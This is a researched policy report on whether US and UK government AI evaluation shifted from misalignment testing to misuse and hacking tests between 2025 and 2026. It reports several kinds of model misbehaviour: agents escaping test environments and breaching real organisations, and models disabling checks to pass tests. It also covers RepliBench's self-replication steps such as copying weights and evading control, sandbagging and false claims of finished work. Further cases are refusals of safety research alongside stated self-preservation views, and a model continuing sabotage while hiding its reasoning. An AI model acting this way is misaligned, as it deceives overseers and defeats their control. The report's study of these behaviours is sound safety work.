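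NIST's disclosures about these agreements suggest a focus on misuse and capability. The centre had renegotiated its older partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the action plan. Developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see everything the models can do. This works well for evaluating capability but less well for learning how the released product behaves, because the removed training and filters may help prevent it from misbehaving. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, with experts from other agencies taking part.

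In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Work on misbehaving models could come under secure deployment, but NIST did not list it separately.

In June, White House officials told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the 2 June executive order on advanced AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal reported that the officials were worried about people misusing advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible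 and praised its published work on the weaknesses of Chinese models.

The pause was partial, since assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, also Chinese models, came out the following month. NIST's list of AI news up to 5 December 2026 shows no later assessment, but the list is incomplete and omits the one on GLM-5.2.

### How much the silence proves

For American models, the lack of published misalignment tests is weak evidence that the centre runs none. It tests these models under confidentiality agreements, and a developer would have obvious reasons not to disclose that an unreleased model had lied to its testers.

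The centre's published results also omit some subjects named in its mandate. None of the four assessments since the DeepSeek study reports a result on chemical weapons, one of the three "demonstrable risks" in the mandate. The mandate also calls for a search for backdoors in adversaries' systems, but none of the findings the centre announced in the five assessments concerns a backdoor. It is more likely that the centre does some of this work without publishing it than that it has ignored direct orders. It could also be testing for misalignment without publishing the results.

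The lack of published misalignment results is more informative for Chinese models. The centre downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, so it needed nobody's permission and had no American trade secrets to protect. The administration also wanted the public to hear about the faults of Chinese AI, and evidence that a DeepSeek model deceives its users would have served that aim at least as well as the finding about party narratives. The centre most likely did not run misalignment tests on these models, or ran too few to report. Officials could have classified the results, but they published the finding that Kimi K3 would help a user with hacking, which seems no less sensitive.

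The published record supports a limited version of the claim that evaluation narrowed from misalignment to misuse. In its public work on Chinese models, the centre tested capability and resistance to attackers, but not misalignment. The government had a political reason to publish these five evaluations, and inferring from them what the programme's dozens of evaluations covered would be guesswork.

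### An order about hacking

The executive order behind the June pause gives better evidence of what the administration wanted tested, because its text is public. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told officials to create a classified process to "assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Cyber capability is the only danger the order names for this testing. The order leaves out autonomy, deception and loss of control, as well as biological and chemical weapons, although the centre's mandate covers both kinds of weapon.

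The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models cross the threshold. The order does not mention the centre, and its parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role on behalf of the Commerce Department. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

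Under the order's voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order explicitly rules out any mandatory licence. Another section tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. A person is responsible in every case the order describes, so none covers an agent that breaks into a computer on its own initiative.

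Hacking skill determines which models the government sees under the order, but the order doesn't forbid officials from using the 30 days to check for deception as well. The models best at hacking also tend to be the most capable overall, so a cyber threshold would probably cover many of the models that people worried about loss of control would want examined. However, the agencies in charge specialise in cybersecurity, and the order gives them no reason to test for other dangers.

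The Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research staff, reached a similar view in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It described the order as continuing an "apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security. Its example of safety was encoding alignment with human values, and its example of security was protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. It expected the agencies to use their 30 days to probe models for offensive and defensive cyber uses. This is good support for the view that security framing narrowed evaluation, from a source with no obvious stake in the dispute, but it is a judgment about policy, and the researchers had not seen the classified tests.

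The same briefing contains some of the better American evidence for the continuity reading. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It requires them to make sure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An agency that took this seriously would have to find out whether a model does what its operators tell it to do. As with the action plan's research programme, the government is still concerned with control where it is itself the user, but that concern does not extend to the test that decides which models it examines before release.

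### The unpublished framework

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The White House said they had met the deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

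Incidents around the same time raised the question of misalignment. In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) described the incidents as breaches by "rogue agents" and the framework as a way to test American models' hacking abilities. Such a test would not measure how likely a model was to start a breach like these.

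The government's handling of individual models that summer suggests a similar emphasis on cyber risk. Forlini reported that in June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before they returned. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, it may contain few surprises for the large developers, but outsiders would learn much less from it because the content of those evaluations is also secret.

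Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Two days after the companies' briefing, Fortune (2026) reported that even much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview given to larger companies, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the document published. The critics in these accounts object to the secrecy and to unfairness to smaller companies. They hardly mention whether the tests cover misalignment, perhaps because nobody outside could check.

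The campaign group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the framework in early September (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it. By 15 September, the lawsuit had produced 132 pages of government records. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus received them from Protect Democracy and wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

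The process was still closed to outsiders in October. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. She proposed that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would make the tests easier to trust, but Liu meant to preserve the order's original goals, so the benchmark would still measure only hacking.

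## Does US guidance still deal with AI agents that misbehave on their own?

Four months after President Trump's June 2026 order on hacking, the NSA helped write guidance on a different problem, AI agents that break their operators' rules without being told to. That guidance is the best American evidence that government work on misalignment has continued. But an agency can give this advice without finding out whether a particular model misbehaves.

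### Cheating in old test logs

In November 2025 NIST published "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", a research post by Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman. The centre's staff had built an AI tool to search transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents did in earlier tests. They were looking for models that solved a task by exploiting a gap between what the testers wanted the task to measure and how they had built it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement".

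Models cheated in two ways. In "solution contamination", a model finds information that reveals the answer. In "grader gaming", it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to earn a high mark without fulfilling the task's purpose.

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of logs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for walkthroughs and answers | 0.3% |
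| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the code passed its tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known software flaws) | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

These figures count only the logs in which cheating produced a successful solution, so models may have tried it more often.

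Hamin and Edelman treated all this as a measurement fault. If a model finds the answer online, it gets credit for a skill it may not have, and a model that keeps to the spirit of the task looks worse by comparison. In the background to the post, NIST cites a finding by Scale AI, a company that tests models, that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked access to a site hosting many of the benchmarks. Hamin and Edelman chose not to analyse whether a model understood that it was doing something unwanted. They mentioned models' willingness to violate the spirit of instructions only in a parenthesis, as "a separate and important issue".

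The post therefore records some misaligned behaviour without studying it as misalignment. Its definition of cheating covers both a model that disables the checks on its own code and one that looks up an answer. Testers did not intend the model to disable the checks, but looking up an answer is harder to judge, since a conscientious employee might do the same if nobody had forbidden it. The table also sorts cheating by benchmark rather than by model, so readers can't tell from it which models are most prone to cheating.

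The advice to other testers has the same purpose. Hamin and Edelman recommended reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes and writing clearer rules into the task. Reviewing transcripts would help anyone who studies misalignment. Closing loopholes makes the scores more accurate but removes the opportunity to misbehave. For example, a model tested on Cybench without internet access will look honest even if it would have cheated with access.

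A test of a model's propensity to cheat would leave the loophole open on purpose. The post's background describes one such test, in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. A model can pass these tasks only by cheating, so its pass rate shows how often it cheats. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The centre's rates are much lower, probably in part because models can often solve ordinary tasks without cheating.

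The centre's staff therefore knew of a workable propensity test by the end of 2025, but they have not reported results from one in any assessment published since. The UK institute, by contrast, reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, according to CyberScoop.

### Incidents without an attacker

By the summer of 2026, agents were breaking out of tests as well as cheating on them. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened. The UK AISI also reported that agents in one of its evaluations had carried out malicious activity on GitHub,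 a site for sharing code.

The federal government's advice followed on 16 October, when NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The centre, by then called CAISSI, wrote NIST's share. The guidance is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and the centre itself fits that description.

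Its main concept is the "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence"). In such an incident, an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A footnote excludes actions that result from malicious instructions planted for the agent to find, or from a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model.

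The footnote excludes agent hijacking, which the centre had measured in earlier tests. The new guidance from the centre and its partners leaves out attackers and covers what an agent does by itself, whichever country the agent comes from.

The agencies also distinguished control incidents, where an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network unasked. But their examples of control incidents also include agents moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation.

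The agencies wrote that they wanted to help companies deal with systems that "do not act as intended or authorized", which is close to misalignment as defined here. Apollo Research's share-trading agent would probably fit that description.

However, the definition covers what an agent does, not why. The agencies list exploiting human error among their examples, so an agent that escapes through a gap an engineer left by mistake counts. That agent might have aims nobody intended, or it might have taken an easy route to finishing its assigned task. A company trying to limit the damage can treat the two cases alike, but someone deciding whether to release the model would want to know which it was.

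In its own press release, the NSA (2026) defined control incidents more narrowly than the joint guidance did. It described them as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, while the guidance also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company. The NSA's three examples are unsanctioned network activity, the removal of sensitive data and break-ins to computer systems, all of which cybersecurity teams ordinarily handle.

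### What the agencies ask of developers

The ten practices are voluntary and cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. To prepare, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give an agent only the access its task requires, tell it clearly what is off limits, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway. The agencies also advise developers to build ways to stop the agent quickly and to design their security on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

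One item in the guidance deals almost directly with loss of control. The agencies ask developers to find and restrict the ways an agent could persist on a system, especially channels for copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or running the model unmonitored. The American agencies therefore treat autonomous replication as a risk to guard against in everyday testing.

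After an incident, developers should preserve evidence, stop the unwanted activity and check that their containment works before restarting the agent. They should then coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and they warn against relying on AI systems alone to monitor other AI systems. Earlier in October, however, METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for such monitoring because of the volume of data.

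The practices include plenty of testing, mainly of the controls around a model. Before depending on their controls, developers should attack them using both people and AI systems, run drills, and bring in independent auditors. This resembles the UK institute's "AI control" research with Redwood Research. If containment is good enough, a developer can limit harm without first establishing whether the model is misaligned. This is sensible while nobody can reliably measure a model's aims, but a developer could follow all of this advice and still not know how often its model breaks rules when it gets the chance.

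The reporting practices could supply some of that knowledge. The agencies ask developers to set criteria for incidents and for near misses, in which an agent almost caused an incident. Consistent reports would show officials which models break their operators' rules, and how seriously, during real work rather than staged tests. But developers currently decide whether to report anything, and the agencies list incident severity scores as future work.

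The government had started on incident response before that summer's escapes became public. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation to a NIST workshop in May, quoted the White House's 2025 action plan, which had asked for AI to be added to existing incident-response doctrine to minimise the damage that failures do to critical services. NIST's bulletin about the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), listed cyberattacks on AI systems alongside harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". This supports the continuity reading well, because staff working from a security mandate included a system's own behaviour among the things that could go wrong.

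### Other guidance on agents

The centre's other work on agents is less clearly about misalignment. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on the security of AI agents. MeriTalk reported that the centre wanted to know which security risks were unique to agents, which defences worked, and how to test, monitor and constrain agents in the real world. The centre asked specifically about "least-privilege" deployment (giving an agent no more access than it needs) and ways to undo an agent's actions. These measures limit the damage whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or the agent has exceeded its instructions on its own.

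Apollo Research used its reply to ask the government to address threats from advanced agents that companies deploy internally, specifically from the automation of AI research. These threats need no outside attacker. The request was framed around security, but it left room for Apollo to raise this old concern about loss of control. The reply does not show whether the centre acted on it.

The centre's AI agent standards initiative has a similarly broad purpose. NIST wants the next generation of AI to be "widely adopted with confidence", to work with other systems and to "function securely on behalf of its users". An agent that pursues something its users didn't ask for is hardly acting on their behalf, so standards with that aim could cover misalignment. But they could equally cover only identity checks, permissions and defences against hijacking, so the aim alone is weak evidence for either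 reading.

NIST AI 800-4 covers the monitoring of AI systems after deployment. It draws on workshops with practitioners and a systematic literature review to identify current practices and challenges. Monitoring matters for misalignment because some unintended behaviour may appear only in real use rather than in staged tests. However, the report surveys how organisations monitor their systems and does not test any models.

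The clearest official use of "misalignment" comes from outside the centre. In May 2026 CISA and international partners published a guide to adopting AI agents. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* lists "behavioral misalignment" among the cybersecurity risks that agents can introduce, along with "privilege creep", the gradual build-up of access rights. CISA recommended limiting agents' autonomy by denying them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems. A security agency is explicitly treating misalignment as a security problem, as the continuity reading would predict. The guide is for organisations that use agents, and its remedy is again to restrict the agent.

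Elsewhere, US guidance is mainly about attackers. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released for comment a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, which now focuses on attacks against agents and defences against those attacks. On CAISI's research blog, staff have written about cheating as well as about competitions to develop new attacks on models.

### A draft on measuring uplift

The centre's newest draft, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is about misuse testing. The centre released it for comment on 24 November with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task. A typical study compares a group given the system with a group that has only ordinary tools. In government testing the task is usually harmful, such as planning the production of a dangerous pathogen.

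In an uplift study, a person chooses the goal. The study can show that a model makes a novice much more dangerous, but it provides little evidence of what the model would do unasked. Uplift could be very high for a model that never departs from its instructions and almost zero for an unreliable one that keeps pursuing its own aims. The draft therefore cannot replace a propensity evaluation, however well the centre designs it.

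NIST's recent AI announcements include no matching draft on how to test whether a model misbehaves unprompted. A preference for studying misuse may not be the only reason for this gap. Researchers have a fairly clear idea of how to run an uplift study, whereas the results of propensity tests depend heavily on the scenario. An agency that writes measurement standards might reasonably begin with the easier problem. However, the impossible benchmarks show that researchers could measure at least one kind of misbehaviour before the centre began assessing its 2026 models.

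Of these documents, only the cheating study goes beyond advice about agents to provide evidence, though partial, of how models behave unprompted. Hamin and Edelman counted unintended actions by real models, but they did not set out to measure a tendency or judge any particular model. The incident practices cover misalignment more fully and have the backing of three agencies, but they include no test of a model's tendency to cause an incident. The continuity reading is therefore right about the subjects that US guidance covers, but the narrowing reading still fits the centre's published testing of individual models better.

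## Did the UK institute keep testing for loss of control?

The British record is very different from the American one. Since dropping "safety" from its name, the UK institute has published tests of whether named models misbehave without being told to. It set out the research plans behind those tests within three months of the name change.

### Loss of control as a security risk

The earliest post in the institute's blog index after the renaming is *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from 11 March 2025. The institute wrote that advancing AI systems "present security risks", including attackers misusing AI and "the possibility of developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems". It therefore counted loss of control as a security risk, as the continuity reading claims.

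Unlike Kyle's letter to Parliament two weeks earlier, the post also mentioned staff to work on risks from the models themselves. The institute was hiring for a Safeguards Analysis team to counter misuse, and for Control and Alignment teams to counter loss of control. The post explained that work on misuse would not be enough because misuse safeguards are "not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs".

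In May 2025, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* made autonomous systems one of six "risk domains". The others were cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, societal resilience and human influence. The institute said it had chosen risks that could cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security.

The institute's definition of the autonomous systems domain covers both "the misuse of AI systems escalating out of control" and systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight. The detailed plans suggest that loss of control was more than a by-product of misuse, because the team wanted to know whether models would try to preserve themselves, subvert controls or directly cause a catastrophe. The institute had defined evaluation as assessing capabilities in February 2024, but it was now explicitly promising propensity evaluations.

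The agenda also describes how a model might undermine such tests by "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming. A model could misbehave so rarely that a small sample would miss it. It could also wait until a date when testing had probably finished, or hold back whenever it recognised a test.

The Alignment team looked further ahead, planning to combine mathematical proofs with experiments to keep AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The team used "superintelligence" in its ordinary technical sense, unlike the US government in 2026.

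The agenda is only a plan, but the government kept repeating this part of it. In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government spokesperson in the House of Lords, listed risks from autonomous systems alongside cyber, chemical-biological and criminal risks. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces her answer.

In the same month, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, discussed autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" in his annual threat update, according to the House of Lords Library. He called this a potential future risk and said people would expect MI5 and the institute to be thinking about it. So at least one senior British security official took "security" to include more than protection from human enemies.

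### Testing whether a model can copy itself

The institute published its main test of autonomy in April 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* describes a set of tests for autonomous replication across the internet. Staff began with that outcome and worked backwards, using a technique from safety engineering, to find what an agent would need to be able to do. They arrived at four abilities:

- getting hold of its own weights
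- obtaining money or computing power
- installing itself on new machines
- keeping its access to those machines while evading human control

From these they built 20 evaluations, each made up of several related tasks. (The post gives the total as 65 tasks in one place and 86 in another.) In one evaluation, the agent has to sign up for an Amazon cloud account and get past simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to forge an identity card and a matching selfie to get past a simple version of banks' checks on new customers. In a third, the agent has to install a working copy of itself across a network of machines, and staff then check whether the copy can do the same.

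The institute tested seven leading models in closed-off environments, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, counting a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. It scored above 50% on the hardest versions of nine evaluations. The models were good at buying computing power through providers' websites, but they failed the identity check completely and struggled to set up lasting copies of themselves.

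A low score is more informative than a high one. If an agent needs all four abilities and lacks one, it probably can't replicate by itself. This is the "inability" argument that the institute had applied to hacking in November 2024. An agent that passed every test might still fail in practice, because staff tested the steps separately and not as a whole sequence.

RepliBench is a capability evaluation, so its scores don't show whether a model would try to replicate without being asked. The institute justified starting with capability by citing other researchers' experiments, in which models had tried to disable oversight or copy out their own weights. It concluded that the models' limited skill "rather than their motivations" might be preventing this in the real world.

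Staff noticed some unprompted behaviour during the tests. Some models claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing, and some refused to continue once they detected that their surroundings were simulated. The institute mainly treated this behaviour as a possible source of error in its capability scores. The US centre's staff later treated cheating the same way.

### Two years of rising scores

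In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. A separate section on loss of control covers risks that "emerge from models themselves behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways". The institute called tracking the relevant abilities one of its research priorities.

Those abilities had improved quickly. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The institute cautioned that its tasks were simplified and that models would be unlikely to replicate in real conditions.

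Models were also getting better at working alone. In late 2023 the most advanced ones almost never completed software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed them more than 40% of the time.

The institute also studied sandbagging, which is underperforming on purpose. Some models could do this subtly when staff told them to. Staff had some success detecting it in small models, but their methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task. They found no evidence of models spontaneously sandbagging or trying to replicate themselves.

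These results weakened the institute's August 2024 argument that capability tests were enough for the time being, and increased the importance of evidence about what models tend to do.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

The institute had published its first evidence of that kind a few weeks earlier, in November 2025. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* covers three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods in full and adds results for OpenAI's GPT-5.

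AI companies already use models in their research, including safety research. A misaligned model could sabotage that work, for example by putting subtle bugs into the tools people use to oversee AI. Future models might then be less safe without anyone knowing why.

To test for this, the researchers gave each model the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. Its job was to monitor or change the behaviour of an AI model. Nobody told it to sabotage the work, but every scenario gave it an opportunity to do so. The researchers varied four features of the scenarios:

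- the purpose of the research, such as reducing self-preservation or simply improving a model's mathematics
- the method, such as writing training data or choosing a monitoring system
- whether the tested model was itself the one to be changed
- whether it worked alone or with a user

Another AI model, also Sonnet 4.5, ran the simulation. It played the user and made up the results whenever the tested model used a tool. In many scenarios the researchers told it to look for misalignment and try to bring about secret sabotage, so the tested models were under some pressure to misbehave.

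Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but the researchers read a selection of them and judged each one they read to be a false alarm. Usually the model had given a reasonable explanation for doing a less than ideal job.

They did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Some of the models' reasons were reassuring, such as the view that an AI system shouldn't help train itself without proper human approval. Less reassuringly, the models often stated that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances and important to keep. A refusal is much less dangerous than hidden sabotage, because the developer can see it. But a model that won't help people make AI systems easier to correct is still resisting its developer's intentions, which bears directly on loss of control.

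Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests when a staff member asked it to help format the text of these same scenarios, saying it did not want to assist research involving deception.

The biggest weakness of the tests is that a model might behave well because it detects the test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without a reasoning step and 36.3% with one. For the early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

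The researchers tried to find out how models recognized the tests. They took ordinary programming jobs from the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran similar jobs through their simulation. They then showed models a real record and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulation was fairly convincing. But models could still reliably pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the work was so sensitive. That is hard to fix because the situations that worry researchers most rarely come up in ordinary use.

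The result for GPT-5 is weaker evidence than the others. Anthropic gave the institute access to its models' full reasoning, but the researchers could not see GPT-5's full reasoning, so they were less likely to notice a hidden plan or a suspicion that it was being tested.

### A larger test in 2026

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, reports a second round of testing with 297 scenarios. The institute tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It again found no unprompted sabotage. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help.

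The institute found no sabotage in 297 scenarios, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. That is a rough guide, which assumes a model had one independent chance to misbehave in each scenario. At that rate, a company that gave the model 10,000 similar tasks could face about 100 acts of sabotage. Real tasks also differ from the scenarios, and all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when the institute asked them to.

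This round included a new kind of test. Staff gave the model a record of earlier work in which an AI system had begun to sabotage the research, then checked whether the model would point out and correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

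Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. In 65% of the cases where it continued the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match the innocent account it gave the user. The figure was between 5% and 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute did not know why the rates differed.

AISI considers these figures less direct evidence than the unprompted tests, because a model may never encounter such a record in real use. It could encounter one, though, if it took over another model's work on a shared company project. A model that continues sabotage might also be more likely to start it in untested situations, but the institute said this link was still unclear.

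These two rounds are strong evidence against the view that security framing narrowed Britain's AI evaluation from misalignment to misuse. The institute had published no such tests of its own before it was renamed. Afterwards it ran them on some of the world's most advanced models, including some not yet released. But the tests covered only one route to harm, and all but one of the models came from Anthropic.

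Other entries in UK AISI's blog index suggest this was part of a wider programme. In March 2026 the institute introduced a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of the closed environments meant to contain them. In April it described work on when and why models act against their users' intentions. It has also continued to research ways to monitor and control AI agents.

### The Alignment Project and the minister's answer

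The institute also funds outside research. In February 2026, it announced the first 60 projects funded by the Alignment Project and said new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. The funding is good evidence that the institute still cared about misalignment, but weaker evidence that it kept testing models for it, since a grant for a new alignment method doesn't require anyone to evaluate an existing model.

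Two weeks later, on 5 March, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, answered an MP who had asked how the department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan said that models could pose new risks by "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways", and that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange under the subject of national security.

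Narayan did not give a precise definition or say whether other departments shared one. But he said the institute was studying both the abilities that could help AI evade human control and "the propensity of models to engage in misaligned actions". That is a much clearer commitment than the government made in its press release on the renaming. By March 2026 the institute had published a test that supported what he said.

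The institute's directors went further in November 2026, when they wrote to the Prime Minister to warn about where AI development was heading (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham told a parliamentary committee that they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes their view that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations". The letter is a warning rather than a test result, but it shows that the people running a security institute considered loss of control important enough to raise with the Prime Minister.

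Burnham's response addressed both kinds of danger. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wanted an international agreement whose first principle would be that AI does what people want and that people can step in when it goes wrong. The announcement also includes £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It does not specify how much of this is for testing or what the tests should cover.

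### The case for the narrowing reading

The UK institute's work still gives some support to the view that evaluation narrowed to misuse, because the institute published a great deal about hacking in 2026. UK AISI's index lists cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. The institute also found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

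It also compared open-weight and closed models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This comparison helps a government judge how soon dangerous skills will become widely available, but like much of the US centre's work, it covers only skill.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest simulated network yet, part of a series built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The network had stronger defences than earlier simulations, and staff had not deliberately planted a way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Staff had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so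 the results don't show what an ordinary user could do.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Another government body can therefore turn the cyber results directly into advice. It is less clear who in government could act on the finding that Mythos Preview continues another model's sabotage 7% of the time.

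The institute published both a cyber evaluation and a sabotage test of Mythos Preview in April 2026. For GPT-5.5, its index lists a cyber evaluation but no separate misalignment test. The institute may have run one without publishing it. Still, the public record suggests that hacking tests are closer than misalignment tests to being standard for new models.

Journalists have often presented the institute as mainly a defence against misuse. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) highlighted the institute's success in getting models to share instructions for chemical and biological weapons and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. This emphasis may reflect what makes a good story as much as how staff spend their time.

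Criticism of the institute in late 2026 was mostly about issues other than its testing for loss of control. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in the parliamentary magazine The House, whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. That criticism concerns the institute's advisory role and would apply equally to a body that tested only for misalignment.

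Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory access among the gaps in Britain's safeguards, as well as the lack of controls on how companies use models internally.

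Neither complaint is about security framing, but voluntary access probably limits misalignment testing more than it limits hacking tests. An evaluator can measure hacking skill by giving a model a target and seeing whether it gets in. Reading a model's reasoning greatly helps an evaluator tell secret sabotage from a mistake, and only the developer can provide that reasoning in full. The institute's reliance on Anthropic's models for its sabotage tests may therefore reflect which company cooperated more than what the institute wanted to study.

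### Counting the institute's posts

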